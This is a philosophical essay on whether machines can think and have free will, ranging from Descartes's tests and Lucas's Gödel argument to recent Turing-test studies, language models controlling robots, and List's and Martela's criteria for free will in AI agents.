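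In his *Discourse on the Method* (1637), Descartes imagined a machine that looked like a person and copied human actions as closely as possible. One of his tests for telling it from a real person was language. The machine might ask what someone wanted if they touched it in one place, and cry out in pain if they touched it in another. But he thought it could never arrange words to give a sensible answer to whatever anyone said, as even the dullest people can.

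Descartes's other test was versatility. He accepted that a machine might do some things better than people, but he thought it would fail at others. He argued that reason works in all sorts of situations, whereas a machine needs a particular arrangement of parts for each action. He concluded that no machine could in practice have enough parts to act in every situation as reason makes people act.

Computers have undermined the premise that a machine needs different parts for each task, since they are universal and need only a new program. A single trained model can also have many skills that nobody programmed separately. How well machines do on the tests is therefore an empirical question.

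Language models pass the language test, since they give sensible answers to almost anything people say to them. Turing's imitation game is harder to pass because the judge has to mistake the machine for a person. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that Turing asked whether judges would misidentify the players as often as they do when a man pretends to be a woman. The figure of 70 per cent correct identifications after five minutes was only his prediction for about the year 2000.

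In Jones and Bergen's experiments, judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73 per cent of the time when it was given a detailed character to play. *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, UC San Diego's summary of the study, reports that the figure was only 36 per cent without one. Bergen concluded that the models could seem human but were not as good at working out how to do so.

Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, dealt with this by having ChatGPT 5.2 write its own instructions. Judges in Finland questioned the model and a person in Finnish, with no time limit, in games that lasted 30 to 100 minutes. The researchers expected the model to fail, partly because its training data probably contained little everyday Finnish. But in 36 games the judges were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided three times. Many took slang as a sign of a human writer, which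 misled them more often than it helped. However, the experiment was so small that the judges could have been right in 23 games without doing significantly better than chance.

In other tests, people have usually recognised the machine. Temtsin, Kaber and Proudfoot (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, also set no time limit, and only one participant mistook the older model GPT-4 for a person. In a test of spoken dialogue, *Human or Machine?* (2026), people correctly classified 84 per cent of the conversations between a human and a machine. But Descartes asked for sensible answers, which a machine can give even if they are too polished to sound human.

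Machines do worse on versatility. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis put language models in control of a simulated humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. Each model practised each of ten tasks five times, kept only the notes and code it had written, and then tried the task in ten new rooms. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. It succeeded every time at playing tunes on a toy piano and adding on an abacus. But all the models together got only five dishes into the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and none got any laundry into the washing machine.

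This is the uneven pattern Descartes predicted, but the gaps are closing quickly. GPT-6.2 Astra completed 41.2 per cent of its attempts at 16 tasks with a real two-armed robot, up from its predecessor's 19.6 per cent two months earlier, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), a Chinese news report. The new model also unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had done in 143 earlier attempts. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks general language models first and second at controlling robots, ahead of any system designed for the purpose, although most tasks with real robots remain unsolved.

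The remaining failures are also in abilities that Descartes didn't think required a soul. He would have called a squirrel a machine, and squirrels move far more skilfully than any of these robots. Machines now do best at speech and reasoning, which he thought did require a soul. Their success means that the ability to talk sensibly is no longer much evidence for a soul. It doesn't show that people lack souls, since very different things can produce the same behaviour.

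### Lucas's argument from Gödel's theorem

In *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, John Lucas (1961) tried to prove that there is one thing no machine can do. His argument relied on a theorem about formal systems. A formal system consists of axioms, which are its starting assumptions, and rules for deriving further statements from them, all precise enough for a machine to check every step. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite. In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic fails to prove some true statement of arithmetic.

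Gödel began by turning statements into numbers. Suppose the symbol 0 has the code 1 and = has the code 2. The statement 0 = 0 then has the codes 1, 2 and 1. Raising the first three prime numbers to these powers and multiplying the results gives 2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90, and factorising 90 recovers the statement. A proof is a list of statements, so it has a number too. Whether a certain list proves a certain statement then becomes a question about two numbers, much like whether one divides the other. Gödel could therefore construct a statement of arithmetic, *G*, that is true exactly when the system can't prove *G*.

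Suppose the system proved *G*. Basic arithmetic is enough to check proofs, so the system could also prove that *G* has a proof, which contradicts *G*. The system would then be inconsistent. A consistent system therefore can't prove *G*, which means *G* is true.

Lucas applied this to machines in four steps:

1. A machine has a limited number of parts and kinds of operation. Someone could write down its initial information as axioms and its operations as rules, so the arithmetic it can produce as true consists of the theorems of some formal system.
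2. If the machine is consistent and can do basic arithmetic, it can't produce its own *G* as true.
3. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that this *G* is true.
4. The person can therefore do something the machine can't. The same goes for every machine, so no machine is a complete model of a mind.

An engineer could add *G* to the machine's axioms, but this would make a new machine with a new *G*. Even a machine that kept adding such statements for ever would have to follow some rule for doing so, and Gödel's method would produce a statement that this rule missed. Turing had already remarked that a person can only beat one machine at a time in this way. Lucas replied that anyone who thinks minds are machines has to name one machine that can do everything a mind can, and that he only has to beat that one.

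The logician Hartley Rogers suggested a machine that would try out unproved statements as axioms and drop any that led to a contradiction. Lucas answered that the machine would have to choose the statements "either at random or according to definite rules". If it used rules, Gödel's theorem would apply to it. Lucas admitted that he couldn't outsmart a machine that chose at random, but he didn't think its behaviour would pass for intelligence.

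This dismissal of chance is too quick, because a machine can make guesses at random and then use rules to test them, as evolution does with mutations. Lucas could have made a better argument from the 1956 theorem about coin-tossing computers. It shows that a machine without a coin can produce any set of statements that a machine with a fair coin can, so Gödel's theorem applies to both.

### Can people know that they are consistent?

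The third step is the weakest. Gödel's reasoning shows only that *G* is true if the system is consistent, and an ordinary system of arithmetic can prove that too. Ruth is ahead of the machine only if she also knows that its system is consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency, so Rogers asked what entitles people to assert theirs. Hilary Putnam suggested to Lucas that people are machines, but inconsistent ones. Every statement follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent system can prove everything, including its own *G*, and Lucas's argument doesn't apply to it.

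Lucas replied that people's contradictions are mistakes, like the occasional malfunctions of a machine. People withdraw a contradiction when they notice it, whereas a truly inconsistent machine would affirm anything. He also pointed out that Gödel's second theorem rules out only a proof of consistency within the system, so a person can still give informal reasons from outside the system for thinking that it is consistent. Finally, he argued that people have to assume they are consistent to think at all.

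These replies show that people try to be consistent, but not that they succeed. The logician Gottlob Frege built arithmetic on axioms that seemed obviously true, until Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in them in 1902. Lucas said that people in this kind of situation would repair their axioms and carry on. That is reasonable, but it means that people can be sure a system is consistent and still be wrong.

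The problem is worse when the machine is supposed to be a copy of the person. Suppose an engineer gives Ruth a program with a hundred billion lines and tells her that it describes her mind. She has no way to tell whether it is consistent, so she can't see that its *G* is true. In 1967 the philosopher Paul Benacerraf argued that Lucas had shown at most that if someone is a machine, she can't know which machine she is. Gödel was also more cautious than Lucas. In a 1951 lecture, he argued that either the human mind surpasses every machine or there are problems about whole numbers that no human mind could solve. He believed the first, but he didn't think that his theorem proved it.

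A machine's failure to prove a truth like *G* may not show that it lacks a kind of mind that humans have. In 1962 C. H. Whiteley offered the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it, so it seems to be true, and everyone else can assert it without difficulty. It would be odd to conclude that everyone else has a kind of mind that Lucas lacks, since the sentence causes him trouble only because it is about him. The reason a machine cannot prove *G* is similar.

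Even if Lucas's argument worked, it would not show that people have souls. A physical process that no computer could imitate would explain just as well why human minds can do things machines can't. Roger Penrose, who defends a version of the argument, looks for such a process in the brain.

### Machines that prove theorems

AI has recently proved some of the most famous conjectures in mathematics. In November 2026, for example, it was used in a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how prime numbers are spread out. Anyone who took Gödel's theorem to mean that machines could never do deep and original mathematics was wrong.

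Lucas expected machines to surpass people in many respects and admitted that the question they can't answer is "a rather niggling, even trivial, question". A formal system can produce proofs from accepted axioms, but its Gödel sentence, *G*, is constructed so that the system can't prove it. No number of successful machine proofs could therefore refute Lucas. They do make his conclusion less interesting, because if he is right, the guaranteed difference between people and machines may be limited to statements that hardly any mathematician would otherwise want to prove.

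Language models also show that "seeing" the truth of such a statement need not be a special human power. A model can go through Gödel's reasoning about ordinary arithmetic, give informal reasons to think arithmetic is consistent, and conclude that the *G* for arithmetic is true. Lucas would answer that the model's own program must have a different *G* that the model can't produce. But his argument requires a consistent machine, and a model that sometimes contradicts itself may not be one. And if Ruth's brain runs on some enormous program, she is no better able to find and recognise that program's *G* than the model is to find and recognise its own.

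### Five powers of the soul

In *Powers of the Soul Beyond AI*, published in the journal *Religions*, the philosopher Angus Menuge argues that five human powers are beyond language models and probably beyond any physical system, including a brain without a soul.

One ability that machines supposedly lack is insight into why something is true. Menuge argues that a language model that has learned a valid rule of logic is right only by accident, like someone who reads the correct time off a stopped clock. The same training would have taught it a bad rule if its developers had used bad arguments, and they could still retrain it until it stopped following the valid one. But a child who grows up in France doesn't speak correct French by accident, even though she would have learned Italian in Italy. Developers can also reward a model only when a proof checker accepts its proofs, so that what it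 learns depends on what is valid. Retraining changes a model's internal connections, so it should be compared to surgery on a logic student's brain, which might make her give up the rule too.

Menuge calls the next power meta-insight, and illustrates it with a colleague's index in which "infinite loop" refers the reader to "vicious circle", which refers back to "infinite loop". A reader soon sees the joke and stops, but a looping program normally runs until something else stops it. Engineers can add an error-handler that detects some loops. Menuge, following Lucas, says that this creates a different machine, whereas a person who notices a loop remains the same person.

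But engineers could include the error-handler from the start, so nobody would have to add anything when the loop occurs. Turing also pointed out in 1950 that a machine could observe the results of its own behaviour and modify its own programs. Whether that makes it a different machine depends on whether one identifies it with its program or with the computer that runs it. People also change when they learn, and we still regard them as the same people. Menuge answers that a conscious being has no separable parts, so it can't be a basic program plus an error-handler. But that claim, if true, would already show that people aren't machines, so the argument wouldn't need the loops.

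Menuge's evidence for free will comes from psychology. Jeffrey Schwartz, a psychiatrist, taught patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder to recognise an urge, such as the urge to check a locked door again, and to turn their attention to something else. After ten weeks, their brains had detectably changed. Menuge stresses that the therapy depends on the patient's own effort, and he takes this as a sign of an active power that no machine has. The results are good evidence that effort matters, but we would expect the same results if effort is itself a brain process in which some circuits regulate others. Menuge objects that no description of circuits includes consciousness or purpose, but this is a general argument about consciousness that the therapy doesn't strengthen.

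Menuge also argues that people know some things must be so, whereas a system that learns from examples can only know what has usually been so. A logic student can prove that a rule will never lead from true premises to a false conclusion in any of infinitely many cases. But she does this with a finite proof that uses mathematical induction, the principle that if a statement holds for 0, and holds for each number whenever it holds for the one before, then it holds for every number. A computer can check such a proof line by line, and the result covers just as many cases. The computer may not understand the proof, but its conclusion doesn't rest on past examples.

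The last power is creativity that goes beyond recombining what already exists. One example is Leonardo da Vinci, who designed a flying machine when there were none. But by Menuge's own account, Leonardo reasoned that since flying creatures and machines both existed, there could perhaps be flying machines, which looks like recombination. Einstein, who gave up the assumption that space obeys Euclid's geometry, is a better example, although the mathematics of curved space already existed when he needed it.

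Menuge adds that language models trained repeatedly on their own output degenerate. In one experiment, a model that started with text about English architecture produced nonsense about jackrabbits by the ninth round. This happens when nothing filters out the bad output. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero became better at chess than any person by playing only against itself, because the rules of chess determined which of its attempts had worked. Mathematicians who worked alone for years without ever checking their proofs would also go wrong.

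### Could a perfect imitation be a sham?

Some people who deny that minds are machines still expect machines to behave as people do. In *Precis of What Robots Can and Can't Be*, Bringsjord (1994) predicted that AI would produce machines that pass stronger and stronger versions of the Turing test, but that attempts to build a person would inevitably fail. If engineers could make a person by programming a computer, persons would be automata, and he argues that they are not. His case draws on free will, Gödel's theorem, introspection and the work of the philosopher John Searle.

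In 1980 Searle imagined sitting in a room, using a rule book to match Chinese questions with suitable Chinese answers. People outside would think he knew Chinese, but he would not understand a word. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. Critics replied that he is only one part of the system, and that no single neuron of Ruth's understands English either. Searle answered that he could memorise the whole book and still understand nothing. The critics can say that his brain would then be running a second system, whose understanding he would not share, though many people find this hard to believe. Whoever is right, the thought experiment assumes that the room's answers are correct, so the argument is about understanding and not about behaviour.

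The other parts of Bringsjord's case face difficulties too. The argument from Gödel needs an answer to the problem of consistency. An argument from free will works only if people have a kind of freedom that no automaton could have, which compatibilists deny. An argument from introspection assumes that people are good at observing how their own minds work. One reason to doubt this is that the volunteers failed to notice that a magnetic pulse was influencing which hand they moved.

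Turing considered a similar gap between behaviour and reality in his 1951 talk, *Can Digital Computers Think?* A programmed computer's behaviour is completely determined, but behaving like a brain seems to involve free will. He saw two ways to reconcile these. The feeling of free will may be an illusion, or people may really have free will although nothing in their behaviour reveals it. He said that in the second case a machine is "a mere sham" however well it imitates a person. He did not know how anyone could decide between the two.

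If free will leaves no trace in behaviour, it gives people no ability that an observer could find missing in a machine. Ruth's friends couldn't tell from her behaviour that she has free will either. Anyone who calls the machine a sham must rely on knowing how it works and on the premise that nothing fully determined is free. Compatibilists reject that premise. Someone who accepts it could still ask whether a machine with a source of real chance might be free, or whether a machine might have a soul.

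### Could a machine have a soul?

In 1950, Turing answered the objection that thinking is a function of the immortal soul, which God has given to people but not to animals or machines. He replied that this seems to limit God's power. An omnipotent God could give a soul to an elephant, though he might do so only once a mutation had given the elephant a good enough brain. The same could be true of a machine. People who built one would, like parents, be providing "mansions for the souls that He creates", not usurping God's power to create them.

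Turing called this reply mere speculation and said that theological arguments didn't impress him. The reply is still good on the objector's own terms. It doesn't make it likely that any machine has a soul, but believing in souls is not enough to rule that out. An objector would also need a reason to think that God would refuse to give a machine one.

A soul might find a computer harder to control than a brain, however, because engineers design computers to withstand small disturbances. If a language model uses pseudo-random numbers, a soul could change its words only by making the hardware malfunction. If the numbers came from a quantum device, a soul could in principle choose the number that decides between "tea" and "coffee", but as in a brain, it could not consistently favour either word without changing the odds.

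Lucas also left room for artificial minds. He accepted that a sufficiently complicated construction might become unpredictable even in principle and start to have a mind of its own. He would then no longer call it a machine, and would say that people had found a way of creating minds besides having children. His conclusion is therefore partly a matter of definition. But it is hard to see how complexity alone could have this effect in a digital computer, because even a very long program is still a set of rules.

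The psychologist John Beloff believed that a non-physical mind acts on the brain. He thought an artificial brain would lack this link, but that only trial and error could show how much this would limit it. He suspected that the mind supplies whatever computers were then bad at, such as intuitive insight and creative imagination. Machines have since improved greatly at tasks that seemed to need both. Beloff also suggested that whatever a machine can fully automate does not belong to the mind. Anyone who accepts this principle can keep believing in a non-physical mind whatever machines do, but each advance leaves less for that mind to explain. Minsky thought something similar happens with the will.

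The philosopher David Chalmers defends a different kind of dualism, one that allows for conscious machines. In *The Conscious Mind* (1996), he argues that experience is something over and above the physical, but that laws of nature connect the two. On his view, a system's experiences depend on its organisation, meaning how its parts affect one another, and not on what the parts are made of. A computer with the same detailed organisation as Ruth's brain would then have the same experiences. This theory is compatible with physical causes explaining everything Ruth does, without a soul steering her body.

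Chalmers supports the claim about organisation with a thought experiment. Surgeons replace Ruth's neurons one at a time with chips that respond to signals exactly as the neurons did. Her behaviour stays the same, so she still says that her coffee tastes strong. If silicon could not support experience, the taste would either vanish suddenly with one chip or fade gradually while she sincerely insisted that nothing had changed. Chalmers thinks it much more plausible that her experience would stay the same. The argument is suggestive but not conclusive, since people with certain kinds of brain damage sincerely deny that anything is wrong. It is also weak evidence about language models, whose organisation is very different from a brain's. In 2023 Chalmers put the chance that the models of the time were conscious at under 10 per cent.

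The thought experiment assumes that a chip can do everything a neuron does. If a soul acts on Ruth's neurons but not on chips, that assumption is false. The chips would follow the laws of physics while the neurons sometimes departed from them, and Ruth's behaviour might change as the surgeons replaced more of them. Interactionist dualists therefore have a reason to expect that even a physically perfect emulation of her brain would not behave quite as she does, though nobody can yet build one to test this.

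## If rules and chance are all there is, does anyone choose?

If Ruth has no soul, then either strict rules fix what she drinks each morning, or rules fix the odds and chance does the rest. Many philosophers think that she doesn't choose freely in either case. Their argument, a fuller version of the standard argument against free will, runs as follows:

1. Either earlier events and the laws of nature fixed Ruth's tea on Tuesday, or they did not.
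2. If they did, she could not have had coffee, because she has no control over the laws or over what happened before she was born.
3. If she could not have had coffee, she did not choose tea freely.
4. If they did not, it was luck that she had tea and not coffee.
5. If it was luck, she did not choose tea freely.
6. So she did not choose tea freely.

The philosopher Peter van Inwagen finds both halves of this argument very hard to answer. In *Metaphysics* (2009), he compares a decision to a fork in a road and says that people have free will if they can at least sometimes take more than one of the forks. Step 3 follows from that definition, so the dispute is about the other steps. But as Shabo explains in *Why Free Will Remains a Mystery*, van Inwagen is even more convinced that people do have free will. He concludes that something in the argument must be wrong, though he can't see what.

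### A thousand Tuesdays

Van Inwagen supported the claim about luck with a thought experiment in *Free Will Remains a Mystery* (2000). Alice is deciding whether to lie, and nothing fixes what she will do. God then returns the universe to the moment before her decision a thousand times and lets events unfold. In the passage that *Van Inwagen’s Libertarianism* (2012) quotes, Alice tells the truth 493 times and lies 508 times (the figures add up to 1,001). Van Inwagen thinks that anyone watching would become convinced that the outcome of the next replay was a matter of chance. He argues that the original decision was no different from the replays, so it was a matter of chance too.

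Suppose God also replays Ruth's Tuesday 1,000 times. If the probability that she chooses coffee is 0.7, she has tea in about 300 of the replays, although every atom of her brain is the same each time until she chooses. Her reasons were the same in replay 412, when she had tea, and replay 413, when she had coffee, so they can't explain why she chose differently.

In *Free Acts and Chance*, Buchak objects that van Inwagen had no right to assume the split would settle. A coin's results settle because the coin has a fixed probability of landing heads, but whether a free choice has a fixed probability is part of what the argument is supposed to show. Ruth might have coffee once, then tea 9 times, coffee 90 times, tea 900 times and so on. Her share of coffees would keep swinging between about 9 and 91 per cent. Pruss (2022) argues that even a stable split would not be evidence against control.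 That seems right, because no other result would look more like control. If Ruth had tea every time, onlookers would suspect determinism, and if the split never settled, she would seem even more erratic.

These replies show that the numbers alone prove nothing. The numbers don't explain why replays 412 and 413 turned out differently, and the difference is just as mysterious whether or not the choice has a fixed probability.

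Laura Ekstrom accused van Inwagen of confusing two senses of "chance" that James had kept apart, "not fixed beforehand" and "without purpose". Shabo answers by imagining a woman, Clara, who is deciding whether to accept a bet. Scientists have secretly put a device in her head that works half of the time. When it works, it scrambles her deliberation just before she decides and makes accepting and declining equally likely. By coincidence, her own deliberation also gives even odds when the device fails.

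If the device works, few people would say Clara's choice was up to her. Shabo asks what makes it up to her when the device fails, since the odds are the same and nothing before the choice settles it. One answer is that her own reasons set the odds in that case. This is a real difference, but it gives her influence only over the odds. The luck objection is about her lack of influence over which of the two possible choices she then makes.

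### Hobart and the horse in the locomotive

Compatibilists avoid the luck objection by denying that freedom needs chance. *Free Will as Involving Determination and Inconceivable Without It* (Hobart, 1934) argues that freedom needs determination. When Ruth snaps at a friend and thinks "how thoughtless of me", she blames her own character. If the act did not come from her character, it would reveal nothing about her. Hobart says that, to the extent a decision has no cause, "a freakish demon" might as well have thrown it into her mind. He claims only that any gap in determinism is a loss of freedom, not that determinism is true.

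Hobart also rejects step 2. Ruth has the power to lift a lamp if it will rise when she grasps it and pulls. Likewise, she has the power to choose coffee if she will choose it when she wants it more than tea. On Tuesday she had that power, even if determinism is true and she was always going to want tea. She would have lacked it if a phobia had stopped her from choosing coffee however much she wanted it.

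Hobart tells a story to people who feel that this leaves out the real self. When a German village was getting its first railway, the pastor explained every part of the locomotive to his parishioners. They nodded, then asked whether there wasn't a horse inside. Hobart thinks a free self behind a person's desires is like the horse, and explains as little as the homunculus that Minsky criticised.

But his account of "could" counts too many people as free. The patients who became compulsive gamblers on Parkinson's drugs would have stayed at home if they had wanted to, but the drugs had changed what they wanted. The philosopher Christian List, who defends free will, also thinks that this kind of "if" is not enough (List (2022), in *Mechanical Choices*). Many later compatibilists therefore add that a free person must be able to respond to reasons. A gambler who would carry on even after learning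 that he was about to lose his house isn't free in this sense. Ruth meets the condition because she would switch to coffee if she found mould in the tea. People can differ in this way even if determinism is true.

None of this gives Ruth the ability van Inwagen had in mind. If determinism is true, she has tea in all thousand replays. Daniel Dennett, probably the best-known recent compatibilist, thought the ability to do otherwise in exactly the same conditions was not worth wanting. One of his examples was Martin Luther, who supposedly said "Here I stand; I can do no other" when he refused to take back his criticism of the Church. People give Luther credit for the refusal, although he said he had no alternative.

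Dennett's example is good evidence that responsibility doesn't always require alternatives, but Luther may have been able to give in and simply been unwilling to betray his values. Compatibilism appeals to people mainly because it explains how a choice can come from a person. Its drawback is that the choice also comes, through her, from events before her birth, and people who find that intolerable look for a way to use chance.

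### Chance first, then choice

In two-stage models, chance supplies ideas and the person then chooses one. Doyle (2013), in *The Two-Stage Model to the Problem of Free Will*, calls the source of ideas the Micro Mind, which uses noise in the brain to vary and recombine memories. The Macro Mind averages out the noise and picks an option that fits the person's character and values. If no option is good enough, it can prompt the Micro Mind to generate more.

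Doyle traces the idea to James's 1884 address. That is a generous reading, because James placed chance in the choice between his two routes home. But in an 1880 essay, which Doyle also quotes, James said that new ideas start as random products of an unstable brain and compared them to the variations on which natural selection works.

The biologist Martin Heisenberg found something similar in bacteria. *E. coli* swims with small rotating tails. When they turn one way, the bacterium swims straight ahead, and when they turn the other way, it tumbles and ends up facing a random direction. If its sensors detect more food, it keeps going, and if not, it tumbles again. So an organism can use randomness without being controlled by it, though no one would say that a bacterium has free will.

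Dennett described a two-stage model in 1978. According to Doyle, he did not endorse quantum chance as its source of randomness, because he couldn't see how a randomly timed quantum event would happen just when a decision needed it. He thought pseudo-random numbers would be enough. Doyle replies that the brain doesn't have to wait for a single well-timed event, because noise is always present and the brain can use or suppress it.

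We can apply the model to Ruth. Suppose she would prefer tea on Tuesday if she thought of it, but the tin is at the back of the cupboard, and the idea occurs to her with probability 0.3. If it does, she has tea. Otherwise she has coffee. In a thousand replays she has tea about 300 times, the same split as before, but now we can explain why the replays differ. She thought of tea in replay 412, for example, but not in replay 413. Each time she picked the best option she had in mind, and she did so for a reason.

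The luck now comes earlier, since Ruth didn't control whether she thought of tea. Mele raised this worry about a model of his own, comparing the early stage to a roulette wheel in the head. But this kind of luck is familiar, and people rarely think it ruins a choice. If Ruth forgets there is tea and picks coffee, she has still made a choice.

She can also reduce the luck by thinking for longer. If each fresh attempt has a 0.3 chance of bringing tea to mind, her chance of thinking of it within three attempts is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 per cent, and within ten it is about 97 per cent. So the longer she thinks, the more her preferences determine what she does. This suits compatibilists, but it is awkward for anyone who wanted the future to stay open, because careful choices would be the least open.

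The second stage is also practically deterministic. Doyle answers that nothing determined the decision before the options arose. But once they have arisen, Ruth's character and the list of options determine what she does, and she controls neither in the way that van Inwagen's argument requires. A pseudo-random source of ideas would give her the same creativity and control. Real chance adds only that the ideas were not already determined at the Big Bang, and it is hard to see why that should make the choice more hers.

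### Kane's torn businesswoman

Robert Kane puts the chance in the decision itself. In his main example, a businesswoman on her way to an important meeting sees an assault in an alley. She has strong moral reasons to stop and help, and strong practical reasons to go on. Kane suggests that she makes an effort to decide each way at the same time. The conflict creates noise in her brain, and the noise makes it undetermined which effort succeeds.

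Kane argues that she is responsible whatever the outcome, because she succeeds in something she was trying to do, for reasons she accepts. He compares her to a man who tries to break a glass table by bringing his arm down on it, when it is undetermined whether the table will break. If it does, the man can't excuse himself by saying that it might not have broken.

The comparison shows that chance doesn't always cancel responsibility, but the man was trying to do only one thing, while the businesswoman is trying to do two. If her odds are even, she helps in about 500 of a thousand replays and walks on in the rest, after making the same two efforts every time. Kane can explain why either result would be hers, but not how she controls which one she gets. Doyle accepts the argument about responsibility but still finds it confusing to call this "control".

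How much this matters depends on what we do with the verdict. Onlookers would praise her in half of the replays and blame her in the other half, although she was exactly the same person until the noise determined what she did. That seems unfair. People accept something similar when they blame a drunk driver who hits a child more than one who gets home safely, but many of them feel uneasy about that too.

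Kane thinks that only a few decisions need to be like this. Those decisions form a person's character, and later actions can be free because they come from that character, even if it determines them. On Kane's view, Ruth's choice of tea could be free because of choices she made years ago. The luck in those earlier choices would then have helped form the character that produces her habits today.

### Strawson's regress

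The philosopher Galen Strawson argues that nobody can be ultimately responsible for anything, whether or not chance plays a part in what we do. When Ruth acts for reasons, she does what she does because of the way she is. To be ultimately responsible for her actions, she would have to be responsible for the way she is, which would require her to have made herself that way on purpose. But she would have done so because of how she was before, and she would need to be responsible for that as well. The same requirement would apply at every earlier stage without end, which is impossible because Ruth hasn't existed for ever. A random change in her character wouldn't make her responsible either, because it would not be her doing.

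The neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument in *Determined* (2023). He describes how hormones, upbringing, genes and culture shape each decision, and argues that these influences fully explain it without free will.

Strawson's argument looks sound as an argument about ultimate responsibility, and it is a good reason to reject the idea that wrongdoers deserve to suffer simply because they made themselves bad. But people also distinguish a competent adult who signs a contract from one who signs it while sleepwalking, without supposing that the competent adult created her own character. If freedom means the control that the sleepwalker lacks, then many people have it. Sceptics can accept this difference but deny that such control should be called "free will".

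### A robot that works out what it can do

John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", thought that useful robots would need free will and that engineers would have to design it. McCarthy (2000) began with the word "can". He imagined a world of connected automata, each following strict rules. In this world, we find out what one automaton can do by replacing its outputs with any signals we choose and seeing what happens to the rest of the system.

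In a simplified version of his example, a counter starts at 0. At each step it adds the number part A sends plus twice the number part C sends, and it never goes down. By A's rule, A's first signal is 2, so the counter goes to 2 and will never show 1. If A had sent 1 and C nothing, the counter would have shown 1, so A can make it show 1 but won't. C can't, because A's signal has already taken the counter past 1. There is a difference between "can but won't" and "can't" even though everything in the example follows strict rules.

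What Ruth can do depends on which signals in her body we imagine replacing. If we replace the signals to her joints with any movements we like, she can jump over a building. If we instead replace the nerve signals to her muscles, she can't, because her muscles limit how she can move. But she can ride a unicycle, even if she has never learned, because some series of nerve signals would make her muscles do it. McCarthy thought each of these meanings of "can" was useful for some purpose.

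McCarthy (2005), in *Simple Deterministic Free Will*, added a mechanism for choosing. The robot works out what would result from each available action, and then does whichever action has the result it prefers. For two actions *a*₁ and *a*₂ in a situation *s*, the rule is

Choose(*a*₁, *a*₂, *s*) = *a*₁ if the robot prefers Result(*a*₁, *s*) to Result(*a*₂, *s*), and otherwise *a*₂.

The function "Result" gives an outcome for each action, and the rule for choosing determines which action is taken. In McCarthy's example, greedy John can perform an action that leaves him with two million dollars or one that leaves him with one million. John considers both as real options, though it is certain that he will take the two million. A robot of this kind has to treat its options as open while it deliberates, because it hasn't yet worked out what it will do. The same is true of Ruth in front of the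 cupboard.

By this standard, chess programs have a little free will. McCarthy thought most animals have none, because he doubted that they compare consequences. He proposed an experiment with apes. A lever knocks a treat off a shelf to the left or right, and six adjustable baffles then deflect it either to the ape or to a rival. The baffles have 2⁶ = 64 arrangements. If an ape trained on 32 of them could handle the other 32 without further practice, it would probably be following the treat's path in its mind and not just remembering which way to push.

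The standard covers how a system produces its behaviour as well as the behaviour itself. A noughts-and-crosses program that compares moves has this kind of free will, but one that looks up the same moves in a table does not, although nobody could tell the two apart by playing them. McCarthy's account therefore correctly implies that Block's lookup table, which matches a person's conversation without considering anything, also lacks this kind of free will.

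McCarthy showed that a deterministic machine can have options in the sense that matters for deliberating. This is weaker than actually being able to take either option. He set praise and blame aside, and suggested the name "imitation free will" for people who, as van Inwagen would, reject calling this real free will.

### List's three conditions

List tries to get closer to van Inwagen's requirement without giving up determinism. In List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, a person or machine has free will if it meets three conditions:

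- **Intentional agency.** It acts towards goals, on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- **Alternative possibilities.** It has more than one course of action open to it.
- **Causal control.** Its beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does. Ruth's intention to have tea meets this condition if she would not have had tea without it, and would have had tea with it in other similar circumstances.

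According to List, people can have alternatives even if determinism is true, because what is possible depends on the level of description. In an earlier example, a hidden number in Ruth's brain decided her drink, and she had coffee whenever it was below 0.7. A full physical description of her includes the number, so only one drink is possible. If we describe her as an agent, we say that she slept well, is thirsty and likes both drinks. That is true whether the number is 0.5 or 0.8, so at this level both drinks are possible. List argues that this is the right level for questions about free will, because psychologists, economists and judges can't explain what people do without treating them as agents with options.

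Even a shuffled pack of cards is open in this sense. Its top card is already fixed, but if we describe the pack only as "shuffled", the top card could be any card. List can reply that a pack of cards has no goals and controls nothing, so it fails the other two conditions. A critic will still say that Ruth's number had one particular value on Tuesday, and that the coffee was possible only in a description that left the number out.

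The two sides in effect have different replays in mind. If God restores every atom, Ruth has tea every time. If God restores only her beliefs, desires and intentions and lets the atoms vary, she sometimes has coffee. List thinks the second replay is the relevant one. But then the luck objection returns at the level of agents, because nothing in Ruth's beliefs or desires explains why she has tea in one replay and coffee in another. List could reply that this happens only when her reasons are fairly evenly balanced. He never orders alcohol in restaurants, because he dislikes it. His friends can predict this, but he says he still has a choice each time.

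List doesn't ascribe free will to everything that might be described as choosing. A mechanical explanation of a thermostat is simpler than saying it "wants" the room at 20 degrees, and it works just as well. He says the same of chess computers, which puts him at odds with McCarthy. The line is hard to draw there, because nobody can predict a strong chess program's moves by working through its code by hand, and assuming it is trying to win is very useful. List accepts that free will comes in degrees, so he could grant a chess program a small amount.

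He also separates free will from consciousness and from moral responsibility. A machine could meet his conditions for free will without experiencing anything, but it would need to understand morality before anyone could blame it.

### Do AI agents already qualify?

In *Artificial intelligence and free will* (2025), the Finnish philosopher and psychologist Frank Martela applies the three conditions to language models combined with memory and with tools for planning and acting. According to Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, he examined Voyager, an agent that plays the computer game Minecraft, and the "Spitenik", an imaginary killer drone with the abilities of present-day drones. He concluded that both seem to meet all three conditions, because understanding and predicting what they do requires assuming that they have free will. He told ZME Science that having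 alternatives requires internal mechanisms, such as deliberation and foresight, that make several options real, but doesn't require escaping from causes.

Voyager is a good case for List's test, since it sets its own goals in the game and changes its plans when they fail. The drone is weaker evidence, because a fictional machine has whatever abilities its author gives it. Martela says these agents have "functional" free will, which he contrasts with "physical" free will. List objects to the contrast because it makes the functional kind sound second-rate. In his view, free will is not a physical property in people or in machines.

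Martela also suggests that moral responsibility may move from developers to their AI agents. That doesn't follow from the three conditions, as he partly acknowledges when he says that free will is necessary but not sufficient for responsibility.
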